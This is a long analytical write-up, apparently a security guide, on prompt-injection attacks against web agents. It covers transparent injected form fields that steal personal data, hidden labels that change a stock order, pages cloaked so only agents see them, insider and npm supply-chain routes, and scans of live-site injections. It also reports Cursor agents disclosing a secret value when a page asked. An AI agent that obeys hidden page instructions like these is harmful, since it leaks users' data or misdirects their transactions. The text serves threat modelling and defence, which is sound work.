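Here h is the original HTML, p is the persuasive text, α is the opacity of the added element, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully visible), and β is its position. E is the insertion method, and Liao and colleagues use two such methods.

Form injection adds a new form, with the persuasive text either in the form itself or in an aria-label. Mirror injection copies the real field, including its style and naming, and adds the persuasive text in an extra attribute such as aria-label. When the target is personal data, the text is a mild sentence presenting the added field as the correct place to enter it. The sentence resembles ordinary help text because it contains no threat or command to ignore the model's instructions.

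Liao and colleagues tried eight positions: one, two and three steps above the real field in the page's structure, the same distances below it, and the top and bottom of the page.

Suppose the brokerage asks for a mobile number before a customer's first order. A person sees one box, but a harness that includes transparent elements might give the model two:

```
textbox "Mobile number" + attacker's text   (transparent copy)
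textbox "Mobile number"                     (real field)
```

If the agent types the number into the copy, a script waits until the agent has stopped typing for one second, then sends the number to the attacker and deletes the copy. The agent doesn't have to press a button. On the next turn, the page contains only the real field, and the agent can carry on with the order.

### SeeAct's two stages

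Liao and colleagues attacked SeeAct, the same research agent that AdvAgent targeted. SeeAct splits each turn into two calls to the backend model, and this split explains most of their results.

In the first call, action generation, the model looks at the screenshot and describes the next action in words:

d = Π₁(i, T, A)

On the order page, d might be "type the customer's number into the mobile number box". The model doesn't receive the HTML in this call.

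In the second call, action grounding, the model turns the description into an action the browser can perform:

(o, r, e) = Π₂({i, h}, d, T, A)

It chooses the operation o, the text r to type and the target element e. In the version that Liao and colleagues tested, SeeAct gives the model a list of candidate elements as HTML text, and the model picks one. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), which introduced SeeAct, identifies grounding as a major difficulty even without an attacker. The best grounding methods it tested performed 20% to 25% worse than perfect grounding.

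A transparent field leaves the screenshot almost unchanged, so it doesn't affect action generation, and the model describes the next action correctly. The model then has to match that description to a list containing two suitable fields, one of which comes with a sentence recommending it.

### Stealing one item of personal data

Liao and colleagues took 177 action steps involving personal data from Mind2Web, which Xu and colleagues also used. They tested GPT-4V and two open models, Llava-1.6-Qwen-72B and Llava-1.6-Mistral-7B, as the agent's backend. They counted an attack as successful if the agent chose the injected element and typed text that almost exactly matched the correct data. The attack success rates with GPT-4V and a fully transparent element were as follows.

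| Injected element | Just above the real field | Just below it | Bottom of the page | Average of eight positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form with persuasive text inside it | 67% | 66% | 12% | 45% |
| Form with persuasive text in an aria-label | 55% | 40% | 18% | 44% |
| Copy of the real field | 70% | 25% | 4% | 38% |

Without an attack, GPT-4V got 78% of these steps right. When the attacker's field was in the best position, the agent filled it in almost as often as it would normally have filled in the real one.

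The copy was the most effective element when placed just above the real field, but it lost most of its effect when placed just below. Liao and colleagues suggest that the model tends to choose the first suitable field it reads, which would explain why the effect of a near-identical copy depends so heavily on order. But AdvAgent's texts, which were trained for a position after the target element, worked less well before it, so "above" isn't the best position for every attack.

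The attack's highest success rate was 49% against the larger open model and 16% against the smaller one. Liao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. But the smaller model got only 10% of the steps right without an attack, and a model that struggles to fill in forms will seldom fill in the attacker's field. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether a stronger model released in 2026 would make the same mistake.

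These results also cover only single steps on saved pages. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment would follow the agent through whole tasks on live sites. They did check the step after each successful theft, and the agent nearly always continued normally.

How much the 70% figure adds to an existing threat model depends on what else the attacker can do. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary malicious script could read personal data as someone types it into the real field. EIA itself needs a script to send the stolen data, so stealing a mobile number this way would probably not meet Iqbal's condition that an attack must need the agent.

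### Why invisible text failed to steal the whole request

The user's full request is a more valuable target. The user gives it to the agent and never types it on the page, so a script watching the form can't read it. It may also reveal much more than the form asks for. A brokerage customer might tell the agent which account to use, how much to spend and what to buy next.

For this goal, Liao and colleagues wrote more forceful instructions, with capital letters and a false identity check, for the agent to type its whole task into the injected field. With the element fully transparent, the success rate was 0% for all three models at every position. The agents often chose the injected field but typed the ordinary item of personal data into it, because the description from the first call specified that item.

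The attack therefore had to influence the description, which depends on the screenshot. Liao and colleagues raised the opacity from 0 to 0.2, leaving the text faint but readable. GPT-4V then typed the full request in up to 16% of cases. The best position was three steps below the real field. The other two models stayed at 0%. Liao and colleagues attribute this to those models' weaker ability to read text in images and follow instructions.

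An agent that plans its actions from a screenshot can still be vulnerable to invisible text. AdvAgent's hidden text also left the screenshot unchanged, but it made SeeAct type "NVIDIA" instead of "Microsoft" in almost every trial. SeeAct's second call has access to the task and produces the text to be typed, so nothing in the design forces that text to match the description.

Two differences probably explain the gap. Replacing one company name with another stays close to the described action, whereas typing out the whole request is a different action. AdvAgent's attacker also trained the hidden text on the agent's successes and failures, while Liao and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. Planning from the screenshot made one attack harder, but a guarantee would require the harness to compare the final action with the description and reject any mismatch.

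### What a person or a scanner would notice

A transparent element still takes up space, so when Liao and colleagues inserted fields automatically, some pages had an odd white gap. They also prepared five pages on which the injection was almost impossible to see, adjusting the field's position and size by hand on one. The attack worked on four of the five. AdvAgent avoids the problem by adding text only to attributes, which take up no space on the page.

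Dai and colleagues criticise EIA as highly conspicuous to human observers. That is fair for the version at 0.2 opacity, which puts faint text on the page, but not for the transparent version. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can edit the DOM, but that depends on who the attacker is.

Faint text has to be clear enough for the model to read but dim enough for the user to miss. An attacker can put it at the bottom of the page and hope that the user doesn't scroll that far, though the agent may not look there either. When nobody watches the agent work, the attacker can make the text as clear as they like.

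Automated checks did no better. Liao and colleagues submitted their altered pages to VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web pages for malware, and it flagged none of them. They attribute this to the injected sentences looking harmless. But EIA also relies on a script that sends data to another site, so the result may equally reflect how poorly the service detects unfamiliar code.

Liao and colleagues also tried adding three different warnings to the agent's system prompt, all to beware of prompt injection and rely only on what the screenshot showed. The attack's success rates hardly changed. GPT-4V receives both the screenshot and the HTML during grounding, so it could in principle have noticed that the screenshot showed one field and the HTML contained two. They suggest that the model had no clear idea of what a normal page should contain, and that the persuasive text looked like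 ordinary guidance. These warnings failed with GPT-4V, but a newer model trained to resist injections might heed them.

### Why deleting all hidden text is not a simple cure

Legitimate sites also hide text. They use accessibility labels, which blind users and agents rely on. Liao and colleagues point out that many legitimate elements start out transparent and fade in as part of an animation. Sites also often keep links such as "Jump to main content" off screen until someone using a keyboard reaches them. A harness that deleted all hidden text would break some pages and make others harder to use.

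Hidden text is also too common to treat as a sign of attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* found it in 3.4% of the 142.7 million issues, code proposals and comments it examined, even after filtering out markers that are hidden by design and are not instructions.

Finding everything that a person can't see is also difficult. The prototype filter in *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) checks properties such as opacity and font size, but it does not yet calculate whether text blends into its background. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists other ways to hide text, such as covering it with an image or clipping it to an area of zero size, and argues that a detector should not depend on knowing which method the attacker used.

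Another remedy is to train the model to ignore all instructions in page content, but Liao and colleagues object that web pages are full of instructions an agent needs. For example, form labels may specify the order of a date or which account number to enter. The model has to follow these while rejecting an instruction to enter the user's number in the wrong box, and the two can be worded almost identically.

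Even a perfect filter for hidden text would not stop every attack. *GapLeak* (2026) describes one that requires only control of a legitimate web form. The attack uses no injected instruction, and the agent gives away personal information while it keeps working on the user's task. A threat model that lists only hidden instructions would omit this attacker.

### Pages served only to agents

In the attacks described so far, the user and the agent load the same page. A server can instead send them different pages, a practice called cloaking. Dishonest sites have long used it to show search engines or security scanners a harmless page while showing visitors something else.

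Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, applies cloaking to AI agents. The attacker's server examines each visitor and sends the malicious page only to those it identifies as agents. People, known security crawlers and visitors it can't identify get the harmless page. The malicious page can look the same as the harmless one but contain hidden text, or it can be a completely different page with visible instructions.

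Zychlinski tested the second kind on a software documentation site. Agents received a page that asked them to prove their identity with a secret value stored on the user's computer. The coding tool Cursor complied whether it ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cursor can run commands on the user's computer, which many browser agents cannot do. The test shows that an openly worded request can work on a page that only agents see, but not how often, because Zychlinski doesn't report the number of trials.

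Cloaking depends on recognising the agent. Zychlinski considers this usually easy, because some vendors publish how their agents identify themselves, automation software leaves traces in the browser, and cloud agents connect from data centres. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested this assumption by building a site that recorded visitors' browser properties and behaviour. They ran seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Browser Use, on the site 1,000 times each. They also recruited 56 students to do the same tasks, which were booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum.

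Browser properties were of limited use because several agents shared the same ones. Many agents run in an ordinary Chromium browser, and those on a user's own computer connect through a home network. Behaviour was much more revealing. For example, some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse. A classifier trained on the recordings detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one.

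These results make cloaking harder when the page first loads, before the server has seen any behaviour. But a script on the page can watch the visitor and change the content later. On the brokerage site, it could wait for the agent to fill in the company's name and then alter the next part of the form. An attacker would probably identify real visitors less accurately than Wang and colleagues did, because they tested known agents under controlled conditions and agents may come to behave more like people. Mistakes may not harm the attacker much, though, because a person who receives the agent-only content by accident won't notice it if it is also invisible.

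Cloaking removes the need for visual stealth only against people who load the page themselves, such as a developer reviewing the site or a user checking it afterwards. Someone watching the agent's browser window still sees the page the agent received. Cloaking therefore helps the attacker most when the agent works in a remote browser or a background tab that nobody is watching.

Web crawls are a poor way to find pages served only to particular agents. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their data would not include such content, so its absence from a crawl is not evidence that it is rare. To check for it, a defender has to save what the agent received during the task, because the same address may return a different page in a reviewer's browser.

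## Decide whether a malicious developer belongs in the threat model

AdvAgent and EIA both assume an attacker who can already edit the page. Their success rates measure what the agent does after the edit, not how likely the edit is. Both papers describe two ways it could happen. An honest developer could install a contaminated package, or a dishonest developer could make the change on purpose. The dishonest developer is harder to judge, because someone with that much access to a site may have easier ways to rob its customers.

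### The malicious-maintenance scenario

Liao and colleagues briefly describe a scenario in which a developer who wants to make money could slip malicious content into a routine update of a site's pages. Xu and colleagues use the same scenario and call their threat model "highly realistic".

The brokerage site's developer might be improving the accessibility labels on the order form that week. Vendors of web agents encourage this kind of work, so nobody would find it odd. In the new label for the stock box, the developer tells AI readers to enter a different company. Customers who fill in the form themselves see no difference.

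Both papers cite a real incident to support the contaminated package scenario, but neither cites a case of a malicious developer, which they present only as a possibility. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because seven of the eight people who wrote AdvAgent had also worked on EIA, and AdvAgent takes its scenarios from EIA.

A threat model should also specify how the attack would make money, or give another motive, such as revenge. A developer gains nothing when a customer buys one share of NVIDIA instead of Microsoft, and even thousands of such orders would barely move the share price of so large a company. To profit, the developer would probably have to own a rarely traded stock and steer many agents towards it. Selling stolen personal data is an easier way to make money.

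### Four people who could be the "developer"

Both papers use only the term "developer", which could cover people in at least four roles who differ in what they can change and who checks their work. These arrangements vary by company, so the table gives typical ones, which a defender should replace with the site's actual permissions.

| Person | What they can usually change | What usually stands in their way |
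|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Everything, including the order system and its records | Nobody inside the company, only outside auditors, regulators and complaints |
| Employed developer | Page code and scripts, sometimes the order system | Review by a colleague, automated tests, a record of who made each change |
| Contractor | One part of the site, such as page templates or labels | Acceptance checks, which may cover how the page looks and works but not every line |
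| Thief of a developer's account | Whatever the real developer can change | Login checks, then the same review, or no review if the account can publish alone |

Stricter code review may stop a malicious employee but won't stop a dishonest owner. Someone using a stolen login makes changes under another person's name, so the risk of being identified deters them less, although they may have little time before somebody notices the login.

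It also matters whether a person can change code or only text. A company might let a contractor edit headings, help text and accessibility labels without giving them access to scripts or the order system. That contractor could carry out AdvAgent's attack, which needs only words in a label. EIA's attack also needs a script to send the stolen data, so only someone who can add code could carry it out.

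### Does the attacker need the agent?

The main objection to the scenario is that a person who controls a website can already harm its users. Iqbal's threat model addresses this objection by counting only attacks that the attacker could not carry out with their own capabilities. Iqbal notes that a piece of text never has such capabilities, but a script usually does unless it runs inside a frame from another server.

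To apply the condition, a defender can imagine a person placing the order instead of an agent. If the attacker could still reach the goal, the attack doesn't need the agent, and making the agent more robust won't prevent it. The answer depends on the attacker's access as well as the goal.

| Goal | Attacker can change scripts or the order system | Attacker can change only text and labels |
|---|---|---|
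| Steal a card number typed on the page | Agent not needed | Agent needed |
| Change which share the customer buys | Agent not needed | Agent needed |
| Learn the user's full request | Agent needed | Agent needed |
| Act on another site in the user's name | Agent needed | Agent needed |

A short script can read a card number as a person or an agent types it, just as one could read the mobile number in the EIA example. Anyone who can install EIA's script could therefore use a similar script to steal the number from the real field, without attacking the agent.

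Some sites put the card form in a frame from a payment company, so the browser stops the site's own scripts from reading it. But a dishonest developer could replace that frame with a lookalike form that would fool people as well as agents, so the developer still doesn't need an agent.

**Changing the order.** A developer who controls the order form can use a traditional web attack to make an agent buy the wrong item. Liao and colleagues suggest that such attacks cannot do this, which is true when the attacker can edit only text. The developer's script could submit NVIDIA's ticker while the box still shows "Microsoft". A developer with access to the order system could change the order after it arrives and make the confirmation page show the wrong information. This would deceive a careful user more effectively than AdvAgent does, because AdvAgent leaves the wrong name visible in the box.

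Before customers used agents, the contractor who can edit only labels could at worst mislead people with visible text. If an agent follows instructions in hidden labels, the same permission nearly lets the contractor change customers' orders.

**Learning the full request.** As noted for EIA, a script on the page can't read what the user told the agent. If a customer asks the agent to buy one Microsoft share and mentions that they are about to sell a house, the brokerage would learn about the share but not the house. This is Liao and colleagues' main reply to the objection, and it is a good one, because even full control of the site doesn't give the attacker that information.

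The EIA results support the malicious-developer scenario less than the 70% headline figure suggests. That figure is for personal data that a script could have stolen anyway. The attack worked worst on data that a script could not have stolen, with a success rate of at most 16%.

The full request may become more valuable to attackers. Liao and colleagues studied users who gave the agent only the information the task required, but they expect future agents to control more of a user's information and decide what each task needs. An agent with access to a customer's documents could reveal far more than one given only a single instruction.

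**Acting on other sites.** Browsers stop a brokerage's scripts from reading a customer's email in another tab. An agent signed in to both sites can read both, so an instruction on one page may lead it to act on the other. Iqbal cites reports that hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments led deployed agents to leak one-time login codes and card numbers. Those attackers could only post on Reddit, while a malicious developer at the brokerage could exploit the same weakness and edit the whole page.

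### Why use an agent that the attacker does not need?

A developer might prefer to attack through the agent even when a script would work, because a script may be easier to catch. Security tools look for malicious code, and when Liao and colleagues tried a scanner on their pages, it flagged none of them. Sites can also give the browser a list of permitted scripts, but such a list doesn't restrict the text of a label. Filters that search for suspicious phrases also have trouble, because the sentences EIA uses to steal personal data resemble normal guidance.

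A new script that sends data to an unknown server should worry any human reviewer, while a new label on a form looks routine. But the label is in plain English, and AdvAgent's text has to name the company whose stock the agent is meant to buy. A reviewer who reads "NVIDIA" in the label of an empty stock box will probably ask why it is there. Liao and colleagues argue that users looking at the page would miss a well-placed injection, but they ran no test with users or with code reviewers, and the reviewers are the people a dishonest developer most needs to fool.

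Some injections on live sites could pass for ordinary code. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's report for the security company Forcepoint, describes one hidden with a standard style name that many honest sites use for screen-reader text. Another was in a code comment, under a heading that resembled a developer's note about "AI funnies". Sewani interprets both as ways to get past a reviewer, but the heading may equally have been written by someone who found the injection funny.

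A malicious developer might also prefer a misleading label to a script because the label could shift blame to the agent. If a script changes an order, the brokerage's records may show one company in the form and another in the submitted order. If a label misleads the agent, the records show that the customer's agent typed "NVIDIA" and pressed the button, which looks like the agent's mistake. Investigators might look only at the agent's vendor. The brokerage's change history would still contain the label and the name of the account that added it, but investigators would have to think to check it.

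However, attacking through the agent is unreliable. It affects only customers who use agents, and only if the harness passes the label to the model and the model follows it. A script works on every customer, so a developer who can publish code without review would have little reason to use the agent for anything a script can do. The scenario is most plausible for people who can edit text but not code, and at companies that review code closely but let text changes through.

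### The dispute over trusting the site

Researchers who build defences often rule out a malicious developer. Iqbal assumes that the site operator is honest and trusts whatever the site's own responses and scripts deliver. The proposed defence, INTACT, prompts the user before acting on third-party content, so it wouldn't prompt them about a label written by the brokerage's own developer.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar choice for an agent that writes a program for its task before it sees the live site. The paper considers attacks by commenters, reviewers, forum users, outside sellers and advertisers, but assumes that website operators do not take part. Its security guarantees hold only if the site's backend, among other components, works correctly.

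Chow and colleagues also exclude what they call outcome manipulation, in which an attacker changes the result of the user's task without adding any new operation. Their example is a seller whose injected text makes an agent buy a counterfeit. The share swap on the brokerage site is the same kind of attack, because the agent still types into the right box and only the company's name changes. Their threat model therefore excludes the brokerage example because of both its attacker and its goal.

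Their design might resist AdvAgent anyway. A program written in advance would presumably already contain the name "Microsoft", so a hidden label could not change it. But if the program asked the site for Microsoft's listing, a dishonest brokerage could return NVIDIA's.

Trusting the operator is a reasonable limit for this kind of defence. Both systems protect the user by treating outsiders' content differently from the site's own, which does little good if the operator is hostile. Neither Iqbal nor Chow and colleagues present evidence that site staff are honest, but they don't need to, because they are defining what their systems protect against. A defender who adopts either system still has to decide how to handle the risk from the site's own staff.

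*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls it unrealistic in practice to assume, as EIA does, that an attacker can directly modify a site's HTML. Its attacker buys an advert made of text, images and a link, cannot run code on the page, and cannot test the advert on the target agents. *AdInject* argues that anyone can get content onto a page this way, partly because commercial interests make checks on adverts fairly lenient.

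Much of this dispute comes from different uses of the word "realistic". Wang and colleagues ask what a stranger can do, which normally doesn't include rewriting a brokerage's order page. Liao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues consider an insider, who clearly could rewrite it. None of them tries to show with data whether insiders actually do this.

### Site owners who write for AI readers

Site operators placed most of the injections found in scans of live websites. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts (named servers, roughly equivalent to websites) and attributed 78.4% of them to the site's operator. Another 20.1% came from content that sites publish for others, such as job adverts, and 1.4% came from users' comments and posts.

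Injections are still rare. In the part of the data that best represents the public web, Khodayari and colleagues found them on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one in 87,000. This count is a minimum, because they searched for known phrases and would have missed injections with unusual wording or in most other languages.

More than half of the injections, 7,887, were in HTTP headers. An ordinary commenter or advertiser can't set a site's headers, so these injections are good evidence that operators, or the software they run, address AI models directly. But a browser agent doesn't normally read headers, so they are weak evidence of danger to the brokerage's customers.

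The count of hosts may also exaggerate how many operators made this choice. One template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed string forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the total, and almost always on only one page per host. Nearly the same number of hosts used a header called X-LLM. A shared server setup or software package could explain both figures, in which case many of those operators may not know the text is there.

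Most operators seem to want AI systems to go away or behave differently. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by purpose, and some fell into several groups.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
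| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve how AI systems present a person, product or site | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or a system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Disruption is by far the most common purpose, yet the research described above mostly leaves it out. Iqbal and Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that only make a task fail, and Liao and colleagues require their attack to let the task succeed. If users depend on the agent to complete orders on time, its threat model should include sites that try to stop it.

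Owners who promote themselves are the group most relevant to a site that sells something. Khodayari and colleagues' data on self-promotion include 1,040 injections that praise content or products, 542 demands for citations and 502 demands for positive reviews. Some of these totals depend on very few sites. One host, which repeats the same claim to be the authoritative source on 540 pages, accounts for nearly all the demands for citations.

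Google's threat intelligence teams found the same practice when they searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Some businesses had added hidden instructions for AI assistants to recommend them over competitors, and one elaborate example seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Sewani describes a site with footer instructions for AI readers to credit a named person, apparently the site's author, and suggest hiring him.

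A brokerage could do this too. If a customer asks an agent to compare savings accounts, the brokerage could use hidden text to get the agent to recommend the brokerage's own account. The owner needs the agent for this because the aim is to influence the agent's private advice. No employee has to break any rule, and code review won't catch a change that the company wants. This is much milder than stealing a card number, but owners have an obvious reason to try it, and scans show that some already do.

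The injections found so far don't seem to work very well. When Khodayari and colleagues had models summarise affected pages, closed-source models followed the injected instruction in 5 of 800 trials. In six cases across all the models tested, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it, so a warning from the agent doesn't mean the user is safe. The injections were mostly crude commands, and a site owner who tested different wordings, as AdvAgent does, would presumably find more effective ones.

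### Sites built to deceive

Some sites exist to cheat their visitors, so the owner is the attacker and no honest company reviews the changes. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, reports injections "deployed by malicious websites". These include attempts to trigger unauthorised transactions, to get a scam advert past an AI reviewer, and to promote a phishing site that impersonates a well-known betting platform.

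Sewani found two attempts to obtain money among the ten examples from live sites. One contained step-by-step instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and the other directed agents to a donation page. Sewani considers the PayPal text ready for immediate use, but doesn't document any agent obeying it or any payment. The PayPal text was in an HTML comment and the donation text was in metadata, so an agent that reads the accessibility tree would probably have received neither.

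Intentions are hard to judge from the text alone. Sewani treats all ten examples as attacks, including one that tells AI readers to refuse questions about the page and write a poem about corn. Google looked at similar material and concluded that most of it, even in the malicious category, came from individual site authors running experiments or playing pranks. One of its examples of attempted data theft was plainly an author's experiment.

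Google's most quoted figure is a 32% rise in injections in its malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google takes this as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. But it gives no totals, so the increase could be from a very small number, and more pranks would raise the figure just as more fraud would. Khodayari and colleagues searched the same archive as Google, so the two sets of findings don't come from independent samples of the web.

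Deceptive sites can succeed without injection. Iqbal cites a test in which researchers asked the Comet browser to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart store. In some runs, it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. People fall for fake shops too, so by the criterion used above, this attacker doesn't strictly need an agent. But using an agent takes away the person's chance to notice, while buying, that something might be wrong with the shop.

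### Insiders at honest sites

Liao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues describe a case in which a developer secretly alters an honest company's site to mislead agents. Khodayari and colleagues report no such case among their 15,387 injections, and neither Google nor Sewani traces an injection to an insider.

These scans could hardly have found a malicious developer, because they examine pages from the outside, where a rogue employee's label looks exactly like one the owner approved. Khodayari and colleagues would count both as the operator's own content. Telling them apart requires the company's change records and somebody willing to say who authorised what, and a company that discovered such a case might prefer not to disclose it.

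How long injections stay online doesn't settle the matter either. Khodayari and colleagues found archived copies from a year earlier for some of the affected pages, and 65.8% of those pages already contained an injection then. Most owners probably know about text that has been on their site for so long, but an insider's unnoticed change would last just as long.

For the brokerage, the data is even more limited. Khodayari and colleagues found comparatively few injections on banking sites, especially popular ones, and suggest that these sites have tighter controls. Public crawls also rarely capture pages behind a login, such as the order page, so every scan described here could miss an injection there.

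### What to put in the threat model

The answer differs for the agent's builder and the brokerage. An agent may visit thousands of sites, and its builder can't check who works at each one, so the builder should assume that some site operators and developers are hostile. The builder should focus on the goals these attackers need the agent to achieve: learning the user's full request, acting on other sites and influencing the agent's advice. A better agent can't prevent the brokerage's own systems from changing an order after the agent submits it correctly, so the builder can list that as the brokerage's risk to handle.

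The brokerage has to guard against dishonest staff with or without agents. Agents increase the number of people who could alter an order to include anyone who can edit text on the order page, even contractors and marketing staff who never touch the code. The brokerage should find out who these people are and whether anybody reads their changes to labels before customers' agents do.

A useful threat-model entry names one person, one goal and the evidence. For example, an entry might read: "A contractor who can edit labels but not scripts makes agents buy a different share. The contractor needs the agent to carry out the attack. A colleague reviews code changes but not label changes. AdvAgent shows that the method worked on 2023 and 2024 models. Published scans of live sites have not identified a case, but they would be unlikely to detect one." If the entry just says "malicious developer",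 the brokerage won't know what to check and the agent's builder won't know what to test.

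## Trace how a compromised package reaches the page

The brokerage can serve a hostile order page even if all its staff are honest, because its developers may unknowingly install a contaminated package. The attacker doesn't have to break into the brokerage. It is often too harsh to call these developers careless, since their only mistake may have been installing an update during the few hours when it was malicious.

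### From the registry to the stock box

Suppose the developers install an autocomplete package for the box that suggests company names. This package is a direct dependency because they chose it themselves. It uses a small highlighter package, an indirect dependency, to put the matching letters of each suggestion in bold. The developers may never have heard of the highlighter, but its code also runs on their page.

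Both packages come from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, the language of scripts on web pages. Packages usually specify a range of acceptable versions for each dependency instead of one exact version. The autocomplete package's list might contain this line:

```
"example-highlighter": "^2.1.0"
```

The caret allows any version from 2.1.0 up to, but not including, 3.0.0, so a project can receive bug fixes without anyone editing the list. An attacker who publishes version 2.1.1 can reach the project the same way.

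npm normally installs the newest version that fits each range, unless the project has a lockfile, which records the exact versions the team installed earlier. Installation may happen on a developer's laptop or on a build server, which assembles the site automatically. Some packages include a script that runs as soon as they are installed, so a compromised package may first harm the machine that builds the site.

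Next, a program called a bundler combines the brokerage's code with the packages that the page uses into a few large files, with most names shortened and most comments removed. The highlighter's code is now in one of these files. The bundler normally leaves out packages that only the build tools use, so visitors never receive them.

The brokerage then copies the files to its web servers, and often to a content delivery network, whose servers keep copies close to visitors. Removing the bad version from npm does not change these copies. As Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* explains, the risk lasts as long as the site serves the contaminated file or a cache holds it.

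Finally, a customer's browser opens the order page and runs the file with the same rights as the brokerage's own code. The compromised highlighter can find the stock box and rewrite its accessibility label. An agent can then read the new label, while the page looks the same. If the brokerage assembles its pages on a server, the package may run there too and write the label into the HTML before the server sends the page.

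Because the file came from the brokerage's server, the browser treats the label as the brokerage's own, and a defence such as Iqbal's presumably would too.

Unlike a developer at the brokerage, the attacker may never have seen the thousands of sites that run the package. This is a problem because AdvAgent's hidden text depended on knowing which element the agent would use next. The attacker could solve it by having the code check the page's address and act only on the brokerage's order form. Unit 42 describes recent npm attacks with dormant dependencies that activate only under particular conditions, so the technique is already in use for other purposes. Because a package can run scripts, the earlier test of whether the attacker needs the agent also applies here.

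### The XZ Utils citation

Liao et al. and Xu et al. both support the contaminated-package scenario by citing what they call a recent report from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, but the reference in each paper is to a 2024 article by the software company Synopsys. According to a footnote in the EIA paper, it concerns a backdoor in XZ Utils, a library and set of tools for compressing data on Linux.

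The XZ attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, contributed to the project for about two years and became one of its maintainers, the people who approve and publish changes. The attacker then released versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way into servers through their remote login service. Liao and colleagues overstate the harm when they write that many systems had already been attacked. An engineer found the backdoor within weeks, when the affected versions had reached mostly test and early-access editions of Linux.

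AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* says the case showed how a patient attacker can exploit volunteers' trust and limited time. Companies that had never dealt with Jia Tan would have run the attacker's code because their suppliers trusted the project.

The compression library backdoor is a weak precedent for attacks through web pages. A compression library on a server isn't part of the bundle that a browser runs, and the backdoor didn't add anything to a page. An attacker who used it to take over a web server could have changed the site's pages, but that would have been a break-in at the server. The papers describe a front-end library that carries the attacker's content to visitors by itself, and there are much closer precedents for that.

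### The hijack of chalk and debug

On 8 September 2025, Josh Junon, who maintained popular npm packages, received an email telling him to update his two-factor login. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the email's link led to a fake npm login page, at an address the attackers seem to have registered two days earlier. The page captured his password and one-time code. The attackers then published malicious versions of at least 18 packages, including chalk, which adds colour to text in command windows, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages.

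Neither package has anything to do with payments, but many other packages depend on them. Junon later told Eriksen, in *We Got Lucky*, that a tiny list-handling utility he wrote gets 300 million downloads a week. A brokerage that reviewed only the packages with an obvious role in its order form would have missed this route.

The malicious code changed transactions in the visitor's browser. According to Wiz, it intercepted the page's calls to the functions that send data or communicate with a cryptocurrency wallet. When it found a payment, it replaced the recipient's address with a similar-looking one belonging to the attackers. The user then saw a page that seemed normal and approved a payment to the attackers. The thefts were reportedly very small.

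This closely resembles the brokerage example. An honest site's page changed who received a customer's money because of a package its developers may not have known they used. But the code changed the recipient directly, without having to influence a model, so the incident supports the papers' assumption about access to the page and not their assumption about how agents behave.

Wiz estimates that the malicious versions were available for about two hours. The attackers also compromised the account behind several packages for the database DuckDB, and the malicious versions of those packages stayed up for seven to nine hours, according to Semgrep's *chalk, debug and color on npm compromised in new supply chain attack* (2025). Junon was locked out of his account for nearly 12 hours.

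Estimates of the reach differ because they count different things. Eriksen says the 18 packages normally get around 2.6 billion downloads a week, and cites an estimate by the security company JFrog that the malicious versions were downloaded 2.6 million times. Two hours of normal downloads would come to about 31 million, so only roughly one download in twelve would have been malicious, though downloads vary through the week. Lockfiles, saved copies and version ranges probably protected many projects. For example, the malicious version of chalk was 5.6.1, so a project limited to version 4 would not have installed it.

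Wiz also found the malicious code in at least 10% of the cloud environments it monitors. A cloud environment can contain many applications, including test versions that no customer opens, so this does not mean that 10% of websites served the code.

### Maintainers who put their own messages on other people's sites

In 2022, the owner of event-source-polyfill changed the package to show Russian visitors a message against the invasion of Ukraine. The package lets older browsers receive live updates, such as the share prices a brokerage might send. Cyware's *Third npm protestware* (2022) identifies the altered version as 1.0.26. A commenter quoted by JavaScript Weekly said the popup gave information about the war and suggested downloading the Tor browser.

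The maintainer made the change using their normal right to publish. No account was stolen, so npm had no intruder to lock out, and such changes can stay in place. Trend Micro's *How Shady Code Commits Compromise the Security of the Open-Source Ecosystem* notes that a similar message was still in another package, es5-ext, when Trend Micro published the analysis. The es5-ext message appears on a developer's computer when they install the package, whereas the event-source-polyfill message appears in a visitor's browser when the library loads.

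The code reached only Russian visitors to sites that had taken the new version, and it changed little on the page. The Open Source Initiative's *Open source 'protestware' harms Open Source* says most protest code only displays a message, but it also describes a change to the package node-ipc that was meant to wipe data in Russia and Belarus.

The event-source-polyfill case is the closest precedent for the step AdvAgent needs, because the package put its author's message on other people's pages. That message was visible and addressed to humans, but a hidden label would have been no harder to add.

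Later protest code did more to the page and was more widespread. Brown (2025), of the security company Socket, found the same script in at least 28 more packages, with nearly 2,000 versions between them. It stops Russian-language users from clicking or typing on Russian and Belarusian websites. An agent with a Russian-language browser presumably could not finish its task there. The script shows that package code can treat visitors differently, and an attacker could replace the language check with a check for signs of an agent.

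### The npm compromises of 2026

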